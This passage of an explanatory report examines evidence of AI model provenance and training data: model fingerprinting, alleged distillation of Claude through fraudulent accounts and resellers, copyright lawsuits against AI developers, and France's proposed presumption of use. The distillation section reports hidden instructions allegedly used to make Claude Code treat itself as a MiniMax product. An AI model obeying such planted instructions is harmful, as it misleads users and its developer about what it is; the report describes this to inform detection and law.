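The internal name was much better evidence, because Cursor's staff had written it for their own use and had no reason to call a home-grown model Kimi. It was as useful as finding "BusyBox v" in firmware. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. It had little reason not to, since Moonshot's engineers had recognised their own model and Cursor could point to a commercial arrangement. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base, which outsiders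 could not have worked out from the name or the tokenizer.

It was harder to tell whether Cursor had broken the licence. Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence allows commercial use, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Du publicly asked why Cursor was not respecting the licence or paying fees. Cursor said it complied through its hosting partner, Fireworks AI, and Moonshot's official account then confirmed that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

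So Du identified the model correctly but accused a company that his employer regarded as licensed, much as Duan and colleagues' search for MuPDF flagged paying customers of MuPDF's owner. VentureBeat still thought that Cursor might not have initially met the attribution requirement. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor named Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2.5 in May, but that nobody had publicly confirmed whether the name appeared in the product.

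### Comparing how two models answer

Most developers will not leave a rival's name in their traffic, so a tester usually has to look for a fingerprint, a pattern that a model has without anyone planting it. Liu and colleagues distinguish between fingerprints computed from a model's weights, which require a downloadable model, and behavioural fingerprints, which require only the model's answers.

The simplest behavioural fingerprint is how often two models continue a sentence with the same word. Unrelated models agree quite often, because "The capital of France is" has only one sensible continuation, so the tester needs to know how much agreement is normal. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, estimate this from a pool of candidate models:

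1. Send 100,000 unfinished sentences to the suspect model and to every candidate, and record the token that each considers most likely to come next.
2. Work out how often each candidate disagrees with the suspect, compared with the average for the pool.
3. For each sentence, shuffle the results among the candidates at random. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the closest candidate stands out as much as it does in the real data. That share is the p-value.
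4. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, add the closest candidate to the list of likely sources, remove it from the pool and start again from step 2. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

The test used 455 downloadable models with up to 3 billion parameters and known ancestry. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors of the suspect model, the list contained both of them 96% of the time and had 2.1 models on average, so it rarely included a model that wasn't an ancestor.

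The method's formal guarantee is that, with enough sentences, the list will include every true source at least 95% of the time. A list of all 50 candidates would satisfy this, so the guarantee is of limited use to a claimant. An innocent developer has to rely on the p-value for protection against a false accusation, and the p-value is valid only if all the unrelated candidates are equally close to the suspect model. Real models are not equally close, since some share training data, and with 100,000 sentences even a small difference could look significant.

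In trials by Qiu and colleagues, the p-values averaged above 0.85 when the pool contained no true source. But they drew the unrelated candidates at random, while a real accuser usually starts with a model that already looks similar.

In a separate test with 100 derived models and 100 others, precision and recall were both above 97%, so the method wrongly flagged at most about three of the 100 underived models. If a company checked 1,000 models, 50 of them derived from a model in its pool, then at those rates it would flag about 48 of the 50 and about 28 of the other 950. Roughly 63% of the models it flagged would be derived from one in its pool.

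Comparing the suspect model with each candidate separately can produce far more false matches, because each comparison adds another chance of one, as it does when one work is tested against many models. Qiu and colleagues found that the older methods they tried produced more false matches as the pool of candidates grew.

A close match also doesn't show who copied whom. If two companies fine-tune the same open model, their models will resemble each other, and if the open model isn't in the pool of models being compared, one company's model may look like the source of the other's. The same thing happens with programs that share a library. Release dates can rule out one direction of copying, but they can't rule out a common source.

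### Pangu and Llama3-V

Two disputes over downloadable models show how much a test's result depends on what the tester compares. In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. They had the weights of both models and compared how the spread of certain weights changed from layer to layer. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

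Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, though it acknowledged using some open-source code. Pangu's defenders replied that the same method gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models that nobody suspected. Pangu's correlation of 0.927 may be unusual, but without a large set of unrelated models for comparison, nobody can say how often it would occur by chance.

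The accusers in the other case had much better evidence. In May 2024 three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. MiniCPM could read characters on the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese manuscripts more than 2,000 years old. Its developers had photographed and labelled the characters themselves and had not published the data. Llama3-V could read them too, and made the same mistakes. Two of its developers apologised and withdrew the model.

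A skill that depends on private data is hard to explain innocently. The other developers might have obtained the data and not the model, but a second model trained on the same data would probably make somewhat different mistakes. Some shared errors are to be expected, because two models may confuse the same similar-looking characters. The test needs only a model's answers, so it would work through an API. Anyone who wants to use it on a closed model should keep some training data private and record the mistakes their own model makes on it.

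### What the owner's logs show

Distillation uses only a model's answers, so fingerprints based on weights are little use for detecting it. But the company that owns the original model keeps a record of who asked for the answers, which is evidence that an author never has.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting answers from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

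| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

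Such logs can show who received the answers but not, by themselves, that anyone trained a model on them, since companies also query rivals' models to compare them with their own. The content of the requests helps tell these uses apart. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which is useful for training a model but not much use for comparing two. Even the smallest count in the table is large enough for fine-tuning, as Sander and colleagues' watermark experiments used 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers.

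Anthropic later made larger accusations against Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic first alleged 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. By September, Anthropic was alleging more than 151 million exchanges from May to July, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. No person types that much, but an ordinary customer's automated coding tool might send as many requests, so volume alone is not proof. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

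Anthropic's February post gives counts, conclusions and one sample prompt that approximates the real ones. An outsider can't check the attribution without the logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and argues in the post that the findings support restricting chip sales to China.

### The accusations of September 2026

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly reached the models through resellers known as "transfer stations". For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists the models they used and the skills they sought, but it presents no logs, account records or tests of the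 Chinese models with these lists.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled American models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and released R1 in early 2025. But the American models it lists include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek did release. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use.

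China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and lacked any legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that a spokesperson also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence. Neither the general defence of distillation nor the advisory's level of detail settles whether these six companies used fraudulent accounts.

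The size of distillation's effect is also unknown. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the published figures don't measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole.

### Evidence in the distilled model

A model's answers may offer clues to whether it was built from another model. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 sometimes answered that it was ChatGPT, which many people took as a sign that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. But people have posted huge numbers of those answers online since 2022, so a developer could produce the same behaviour by training on ordinary web pages. A prompt can also change the name a model gives. The September advisory accuses MiniMax of using hidden instructions to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming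 tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product.

Suppose distilled models give the wrong name for themselves twice as often as other models. If the probability that a model was distilled was 10% beforehand, a wrong name raises it only to about 18%. The absence of a wrong name is also weak evidence against distillation, since a developer can easily delete a rival's name from the training data.

A similar style also does not prove that one model was built from another. Two models may use the same stock phrases because both developers bought the same fine-tuning data, or because both distilled a third model.

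Watermarked answers are better evidence. Sander and colleagues' test needed far less watermarked text when they could use that text as prompts, and a company that has logged its answers to suspicious accounts knows which ones to try.

The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A company could also gather evidence by watermarking its answers to each group of suspicious accounts with a separate random key. If it later detected one of these watermarks in a rival's model, that would link the model to that group of accounts, with a false positive rate the company could calculate in advance. The rival could still say it had bought the answers from a reseller.

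Anthropic found resellers mixing distillation requests with other people's, so innocent customers would receive some of the altered answers. A watermark in word choice would harm them much less than a planted falsehood.

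## What courts have accepted as evidence of training

An author who believes that a developer trained a model on her book needs stronger evidence at each stage of an American federal lawsuit. She first files a complaint, which the judge may dismiss. If it survives, the two sides exchange documents and data in discovery, and she can demand the developer's files. The judge then decides which experts may testify, and finally a judge or jury decides the facts.

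### Getting past the complaint

A complaint must allege facts that, if true, would make the claim plausible, but it doesn't have to prove them. This is the usual test, which Judge Charles Breyer (2026) restates in *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike*. Even this test is hard to meet when the developer keeps its training data secret, as Morgante (2025) pointed out in *Discovery Block In Authors' Direct Infringement Claim Against Mosaic AI Program* after Breyer had dismissed an earlier version of the same claim.

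A group of authors sued the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, alleging that Databricks had trained its DBRX models on collections that included pirated books. They alleged this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something the claimant suspects but can't yet document. *Databricks Beats Authors' Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Judge Breyer found the allegation "far too generalized".

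The authors were also suing over MPT, an earlier MosaicML model, and that claim was still pending, so they kept receiving documents. Breyer had said they could ask to amend the complaint if discovery turned up supporting facts. It did, and in April 2026 he let the DBRX claim go ahead based on the new material and statements by Databricks employees. Most of the details are redacted in the public version of his order. Databricks objected that the authors alleged copying only during DBRX's early development, and not in its final training data. Breyer replied that this was a question for later, and that Databricks might still win on it.

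Authors without a second claim to keep the case open would have had nothing to amend their complaint with. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that another California judge dismissed claims over ten Google models in September 2025 because the plaintiffs hadn't connected their works to those models.

Outside tests should be most useful at the pleading stage, where a claim only has to be plausible and the tests don't need a defensible false positive rate. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 with an exhibit of articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let much of the case proceed. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes him as finding that the publishers' examples, together with widely publicised incidents, made it plausible that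 ChatGPT's users were infringing copyright.

That inference was about users, and the main dispute was never whether OpenAI had trained on news articles. As Lemley and Cooper note, defendants in the training cases concede that their training data contains copies. The defendants argue that the copying is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

OpenAI objected to how the Times had obtained the passages, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to make the model reproduce articles. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

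The objection matters a good deal to whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper, because ordinary readers don't write such prompts. It matters much less to whether the model was trained on the reproduced text, provided that the prompts didn't supply that text. An expert can't check this without seeing the prompts, so OpenAI had a good reason to ask for them.

### Searching the developer's files

In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for its records on the use of Times articles and a complete list of its training data. Much of what is public about the next two years comes from a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct. The motion is one side's account, written by the Times and four other groups of publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026). The court had not ruled on the motion when the parties filed their main arguments in September 2026.

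OpenAI said in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching the training data efficiently. The court therefore ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. The publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and in November OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI says that the Times had requested the change that caused the loss, was wrongly using a temporary drive for storage, and only had to run the searches again.

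In April 2026, six weeks after fact discovery had ended, the publishers questioned OpenAI's designated witness, Vincent Monaco, a second time. They say his answers showed that OpenAI had been able to search for their articles all along, and had done so in an internal project called Giraffe. The public version blacks out the key answers, so outsiders can't judge how much he conceded.

The parties also fought over OpenAI's logs of users' conversations. These show what ChatGPT told its users, but they are weaker evidence of training because ChatGPT may have found the text by searching the web. The publishers asked for 120 million logs and settled for 20 million. OpenAI then wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, but the National Law Review (2026) reports that Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million.

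The first delivery of logs had 19 billion redactions, and Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises discovery, called it unusable. A less redacted version followed in January 2026. Two months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it began filtering out reproduced text.

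The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the suit began, including some after Wang had ordered it to keep them. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million logs and to declare that the full set would have shown substantial copying. If the court agreed, it would be accepting substantial copying as a penalty for the missing records, not because anyone had measured it.

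### Which experts may testify

Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* to decide whether an expert may testify. Bibas (2023), in *Memorandum Opinion*, sums up the requirements: the expert must be qualified, the method must be reliable, and the testimony must fit the case. To assess reliability, a judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A judge can still admit testimony based on a method that does badly on one of these questions.

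In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the start-up Ross had trained a legal search engine on questions and answers from a contractor, LegalEase, which Thomson Reuters said had copied from its legal database, Westlaw. Thomson Reuters's expert, Jonathan Krein, concluded that the copying was systematic. Judge Bibas did not object to an expert saying so, but he left until trial the question of whether Krein's method for measuring similarity was reliable.

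The judge excluded one opinion by the economist Alan Cox, who had searched the internet for signs of a market in legal training data and concluded that one was highly unlikely to develop. Nobody could rigorously repeat the searches, and Cox had given no testable method. An expert testifying about a closed model could have the same problem if she kept poor records and the developer has since replaced the model.

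Judges often leave disputes about an expert's factual assumptions to cross-examination, as Bibas did with several witnesses. A membership test with badly matched comparison texts might therefore reach a jury. No court appears to have ruled on whether such a test, a planted string or a watermark in text can prove what a language model was trained on. The table is therefore a forecast, and it includes text found in a binary for comparison.

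| Evidence | Error rate an expert could defend | Likely attack |
|---|---|---|
| Planted random string | At most k/N, by proof | The owner did not draw or record the string as she says |
| Watermarked wording | Calculated from the secret key | Repeated phrases, or one key for many documents, made the p-value too small |
| Membership or dataset inference | No upper limit for unmarked text | The comparison texts differ in age, style or polish |
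| Long verbatim passage | Tiny for 50 or more tokens of ordinary prose | The passage was in the prompt, on the web or in other people's quotations |
| Similarity between two models | Measured on small open models of known ancestry | Both models come from a third |
| Text in a binary | Estimated by searching unrelated programs | Both programs use the same library |

Of these, membership inference is the most open to challenge. An opposing lawyer could dispute it simply by citing Zhang and colleagues' paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*.

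The Mosaic case seems to contain the nearest thing to a statistical test of training that a party has put before an American court. The authors' expert used a language model to help him judge whether the defendants' model had memorised the authors' styles and works. *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (Mealey's, 2026) reports the defendants' argument that prompting ChatGPT and repeating its answers is not expertise. It also reports the authors' reply in August that he easily passes a low bar. Judge Breyer has moved the hearing from 30 October to 18 December 2026, according to *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these suits.

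An expert can test a language model used to detect memorisation by showing it the disputed model's continuations of books published after training ended and counting its false positives. Without this count, the method has no known error rate. A finding that the disputed model writes in a well-known author's style would add little, because a model can learn that style from imitators.

A proposed Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, such as a printout from a commercial copying detector. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the rules committee sent it back for further study in June 2026. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) says a meeting with technical experts was due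 on 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any such rule is more than three years away. The rule would rarely affect the tests in the table, because a party will nearly always need an expert to explain them, and Rule 702 already covers that expert.

### Six million articles in the training data

On 4 September 2026 both sides in the Times case asked Stein for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the important facts aren't genuinely in dispute. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) compares the briefs. The publishers list more than 10.8 million works, and by OpenAI's account the publishers' experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of them in training.

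The publishers' evidence is a comparison of their articles with the defendants' copies. The Times and the Daily News papers seek judgment only on articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. The experts remove quoted material before comparing the texts. The other articles would go to a jury.

A 500-word article has 498 three-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle breaks three of them. The article could therefore differ from OpenAI's copy in 33 scattered words and still pass, if at least one run of 16 consecutive words matches. Another newspaper's report of the same event would normally fail by a wide margin.

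This is much closer to comparing binaries than to testing a model. Both sides' experts can run the comparison on the same files, and removing quotations serves the same purpose as removing shared library code. The comparison also produces a list of individual works, which Hellwig failed to give the court in his case against VMware.

The publishers' experts also tried extraction. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), they sent more than 250 million prompts, including to models OpenAI never released, and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, with an average of less than 4.4% of the text of each of those.

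If OpenAI used 58% of the works (6.3 of 10.8 million), extraction missed more than 95% of those it used. The comparison is rough, because the two figures don't cover exactly the same publishers and the defendant's lawyers made both public. But these experts had access that ordinary outsiders don't get, so an outsider would probably miss even more.

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, and the longest that anyone identified was 43 words. OpenAI uses these low figures to argue that ChatGPT is no substitute for a newspaper, not that it never trained on news. It says it trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl that included news articles, and defends that as fair use.

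The publishers also say that OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which contains more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, under a licence limited to non-commercial education, research and technology development. A model's answers could hardly have shown that OpenAI took articles from that collection.

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that Stein was expected to decide in the coming months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027. Nobody had reported a ruling by early December.

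### Books, lyrics and stock photographs

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the decisive evidence was a record of downloads. The *Order on Class Certification* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California states that an Anthropic co-founder downloaded 196,640 pirated books from Books3 in early 2021. Each text came with a filename, so a search can check for most titles without statistical tests. The court held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not. Duane Morris (2025) reports that the parties then settled for $1.5 billion over how Anthropic had acquired the books.

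Meta's own conduct also established its use of the plaintiffs' books in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Mintz's *Two Northern District of California Judges Find Some Copying* (2025) reports that the company first tried to license books from major publishers and then downloaded them from pirate collections. Testers could not get Meta's Llama model to write more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book, but the plaintiffs did not need longer excerpts because Meta's use of the books was not in doubt.

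Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training in June 2025, largely because the authors suing the company had too little evidence of harm to their market. Their claims over the downloading continue, and Contreras (2026) listed a trial on the remaining issues for July. He also records that an appeal court heard argument in the Ross case in June, after the trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defence.

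Reproduced text was more important as evidence in a German case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT wrote out the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA. It compared the answers with the lyrics and reasoned that texts so long and complex could not have come out by coincidence. The same reasoning supports using extraction as evidence of training. But the court took it as given that the lyrics were in the training data and had to decide whether the model had memorised them, so it did not need to infer the training itself. The judgment was open to appeal.

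In its London case against Stability AI, the photo agency Getty Images had outside evidence of training. Some pictures made by Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, bore distorted copies of the watermark that Getty prints across its previews. A garbled watermark has no sensible purpose in a new picture, so it suggests copying, as a duplicated programming mistake does in software. Stability accepted that it had used at least some Getty images in training.

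Getty dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It won a narrow trade mark ruling over the watermarks but lost its argument that the model was itself an infringing copy, which the judge gave it permission to appeal.

### Who supplied the deciding evidence

People who follow these cases might conclude that outside evidence opens a case and the developer's own records decide it.

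| Case | What the claim started from | What showed the use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times v. OpenAI | Articles reproduced by ChatGPT | Search of the training data | Summary judgment motions pending |
| Mosaic (DBRX claim) | A suspicion, which the judge dismissed | Documents and employee statements, still in dispute | Hearing due on 18 December |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Public information about Books3 | Download records | Settled |
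| Kadrey v. Meta | Meta's published list of training sources | Meta's records | Training claim lost; downloading claims continue |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Lyrics reproduced by ChatGPT | The lyrics, compared with the answers | Judgment for GEMA, open to appeal |
| Getty v. Stability AI | Watermarks in generated pictures | Stability's admission | Training claim dropped; appeal allowed on another point |

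The second half of the pattern holds up fairly well. The model's output provided much of the proof only in the GEMA case, and none of the six cases has depended on a p-value. The first half is weaker, because only three of the six started from model output. Bartz and Kadrey started from public documents about datasets. Meta named Books3 in its paper on the first Llama model but was much vaguer about its sources afterwards. If other developers do the same, future claimants will have to rely more on tests of the model to get past the complaint stage.

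The six are also a selected group, since all the defendants were large companies within reach of a court and most had kept usable records. Law360 reports that in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over messages about a set of pirated books that the company had deleted and had allegedly used to train ChatGPT. When a developer deletes a dataset, the developer's messages can be the best remaining record of it.

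### Excluding other explanations

Copyright claimants have long proved copying by showing that the defendant had access to a work and produced something similar. In *Proof After Compression* (2026), Jie Wang, a legal scholar in China, argues that training breaks the link between a work and a model's answers, because it compresses millions of works into one model and nobody can then recover which work contributed which feature. Wang proposes that courts stop trying to reconstruct the link and check four conditions instead (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang on Copyright Proof in AI Systems*, 2026).

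A court can observe three of them: the circumstances of the training, the model's capacity to retain what it was trained on, and the features of the output. It reaches the fourth by elimination, asking whether anything other than the work explains the resemblance. Wang calls this procedure Risk Path Proof. It allocates burdens according to what can be observed, and a defendant who disputes the link must offer specific alternative explanations. The claimant still has to prove copying, and any resemblance that the alternatives don't explain must be in material that copyright protects.

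If a model wrote 100 words of a newspaper column with its search tool off, the developer would have to point to, say, forty other websites that quote the paragraph, rather than simply answer that the words might have come from anywhere. This is sensible because the developer can search its training data and the columnist can't.

Wang's premise is true of the model, but the developer may still have the files. In the Times case, the experts could look for each article in the training data, and a direct match is stronger evidence than any argument by elimination. The proposal is most useful when the developer has deleted its data or a court can't get access to it.

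Inferring training from a model's output works only if the output resembles the work. Llama did not reproduce Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, so if Kadrey had been unable to get Meta's records, he could not have relied on resemblance instead.

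## Making the developer disclose or disprove

If a model doesn't reproduce an author's book and her lawyers can't get the developer's files, she has no way left to test whether the model was trained on it. Lawmakers can help her by making developers publish what they trained on, or by telling courts to assume that a developer used a work unless the developer shows otherwise. France, whose civil courts have nothing as broad as American discovery, has been trying the second approach.

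### The French presumption of use

In December 2025 six French senators, including Laure Darcos, proposed a presumption of use. The Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026), a committee summary, explains that two ministries had spent months trying to get copyright owners and AI companies to agree on payment. The talks ended in November without a deal. The senators had already said they would propose a presumption if the talks failed, and a tax on AI companies' French revenue if the presumption failed too.

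The Sénat's bill *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would add article L. 331-4-1 to France's intellectual property code. A civil court would presume that the provider of an AI model or system used a protected work once an "indication" (*indice*) makes this plausible. The indication would have to concern how the provider developed or deployed the system, or what the system produced. The provider could overturn the presumption by proving that it did not use the work. The rule would also apply to lawsuits already under way.

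Before voting, the Senate consulted the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises on bills. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) found no conflict with the constitution or EU law. It stressed that courts would presume only that a work was used, not that its copyright was infringed. EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they had lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out, so a developer presumed to have used a novel could still win under that exception.

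The presumption also covers companies that build an application on somebody else's model, even though those companies may never have handled the work in question. The Conseil d'État points out that such a company can bring the model's developer into the case and pass on some or all of its liability.

The Senate adopted the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026.

### What makes use plausible

One indication is enough, and the article doesn't define the term. According to the Conseil d'État, any fact can serve, including a model's answers, a technical expert's findings, a scientific article or a developer's public statement. Facts from discovery in a foreign court also count, so French publishers could rely on records from American lawsuits.

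Emmanuel Maurel, the deputy in charge of the bill in the National Assembly, gives examples of evidence he would accept in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026). They include proof that a developer used pirate libraries, a model's ability to recite long extracts from books, and output in an author's style, such as the images imitating Studio Ghibli that spread online in March 2025.

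Of these examples, a long verbatim passage is excellent evidence, but an imitation is much weaker, because a model can learn an author's style from other texts. Suppose a model can imitate 90 of every 100 famous authors whose books the developer used, and 60 of every 100 whose books it left out. If the chance that the developer used an author's books starts at 50%, a good imitation raises it only to 60%. Jean Bodart, a deputy whose group supported the bill, made the same objection in committee and called the definition too broad.

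A membership test is a poor way to prove training, but an expert's report on one might also be enough to shift the burden to the developer, if the judge found that it made use plausible. The test's false positives would then matter a good deal. In the earlier example of a publisher testing 1,000 works at a 5% false positive rate, the developer would have to answer for 30 titles it had used and 45 it hadn't.

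### Amendments and delays

The Assembly's culture committee approved the Senate's text without changes on 2 June. Maurel opposed every amendment because an identical text would become law without going back to the Senate, and he thought this was the only way to finish before parliament stopped work for the 2027 presidential election.

Several of the rejected amendments would have required stronger indications or narrowed the rule, all of them from deputies in President Macron's party:

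- Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° AC15*, asked for a set of "concordant and serious" indications in place of a single one. She argued that the low threshold would encourage unfounded lawsuits. Maurel replied that authors would then have to prove the very thing the presumption was meant to spare them.
- Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N° AC6*, set three conditions, all of which an author would have to meet. The work had to resemble the declared or identifiable training data, the model had to be able to reproduce characteristic parts of it, and the developer had to lack documents showing that it had excluded the work.
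- Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N° AC9*, exempted any developer that met the EU's transparency duties.
- Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N° AC8*, limited the presumption to works whose owners had opted out.

Bothorel's three conditions would have excluded most authors, because models can recite very few books. His exemption for developers who meet the EU's duties would have left little of the bill, since they can meet those duties without naming a single book. Thevenot's version is the most defensible of the four. Under it, a court could still have accepted a verbatim passage combined with a record of downloads as evidence, but not an imitation of style alone.

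Deputies ran out of time to debate the bill in June (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale*, 2026). It returned to the agenda on 19 November, a day reserved for the Socialist group's bills. The day before, the culture committee adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The far-right National Rally then proposed a series of changes to it, which *PPL Darcos* describes as an attempt to slow the bill down.

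Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée* (2026) reports that the deputies again ran out of time before reaching a vote. The presumption is therefore not law. If the Assembly later adopts the compromise, the amended bill will have to go back to the Senate, the delay Maurel wanted to avoid.

### Is the proof impossible?

Supporters argue that only the developer knows what it trained on, so it should produce the evidence. They also hope few cases will reach court. A developer that expects to have to prove it didn't use a work has a reason to buy a licence beforehand, and Maurel says some companies began negotiating because of the bill.

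Opponents reply that nobody can prove this kind of negative. In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), Alexandre Rudoni of the law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader writes that a developer can't show that a particular work went unused among "billions of parameters". But parameters are the model's weights, and the developer would search its training files instead. The publishers suing OpenAI have searched its training files for more than ten million articles. The proof is nearly impossible for a developer that deleted its data or never recorded it. Maurel thinks developers should bear that risk because they chose the data.

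Rudoni's other main argument is that the presumption adds nothing because a claimant can already ask the court to appoint an expert. But the presumption would matter if the expert found no usable records. The author would probably lose such a case today, while the developer would under the bill. The Conseil d'État describes a milder effect, in which the judge weighs the evidence from both sides and neither carries the whole burden of proof. It also says an expert could examine the developer's data without exposing trade secrets.

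Rudoni predicts a French version of copyright trolling, in which people sue mainly to extract settlements. Maurel answers that lawsuits are expensive for authors. That is true of a novelist but less so of a large collecting society or a firm that buys up claims. The industry also warns that some models could leave France, but Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that the industry hasn't named one.

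### What developers already have to publish

Maurel would prefer full disclosure to a presumption, but says that only the EU can require it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. According to Maurel, the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks them to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

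A developer that scraped 20 million domains would list two million. These probably supply most of the text, since a few websites are far larger than the rest. But a poet's own site with forty pages is unlikely to be among them, and the list doesn't show which pages the developer used from each domain. If someone had copied her poems to a larger site, only that site's name would appear. Organisations of authors and journalists rejected the template in July 2025 as a betrayal of the Act's aims. Under the Act's preamble, the AI Office, which supervises these developers, is not to check training data work by work.

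California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, with details such as the sources or owners of the data, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted material. A developer can meet the copyright requirement by saying that its datasets include such material, so the summary need not tell a novelist whether her own book was used. The law creates no auditor. Developers object that even this much disclosure is too much, and Elon Musk's xAI sued in late 2025, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets.

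Another California bill, AB 412, would have let copyright owners ask a developer whether it had used their registered works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that developers can't work out who owns most of what is on the web, and that the cost would favour the largest companies. The bill passed the state Assembly in 2025 but stalled in the Senate that year.

| Rule | Status | Level of detail | Who can check it |
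|---|---|---|---|
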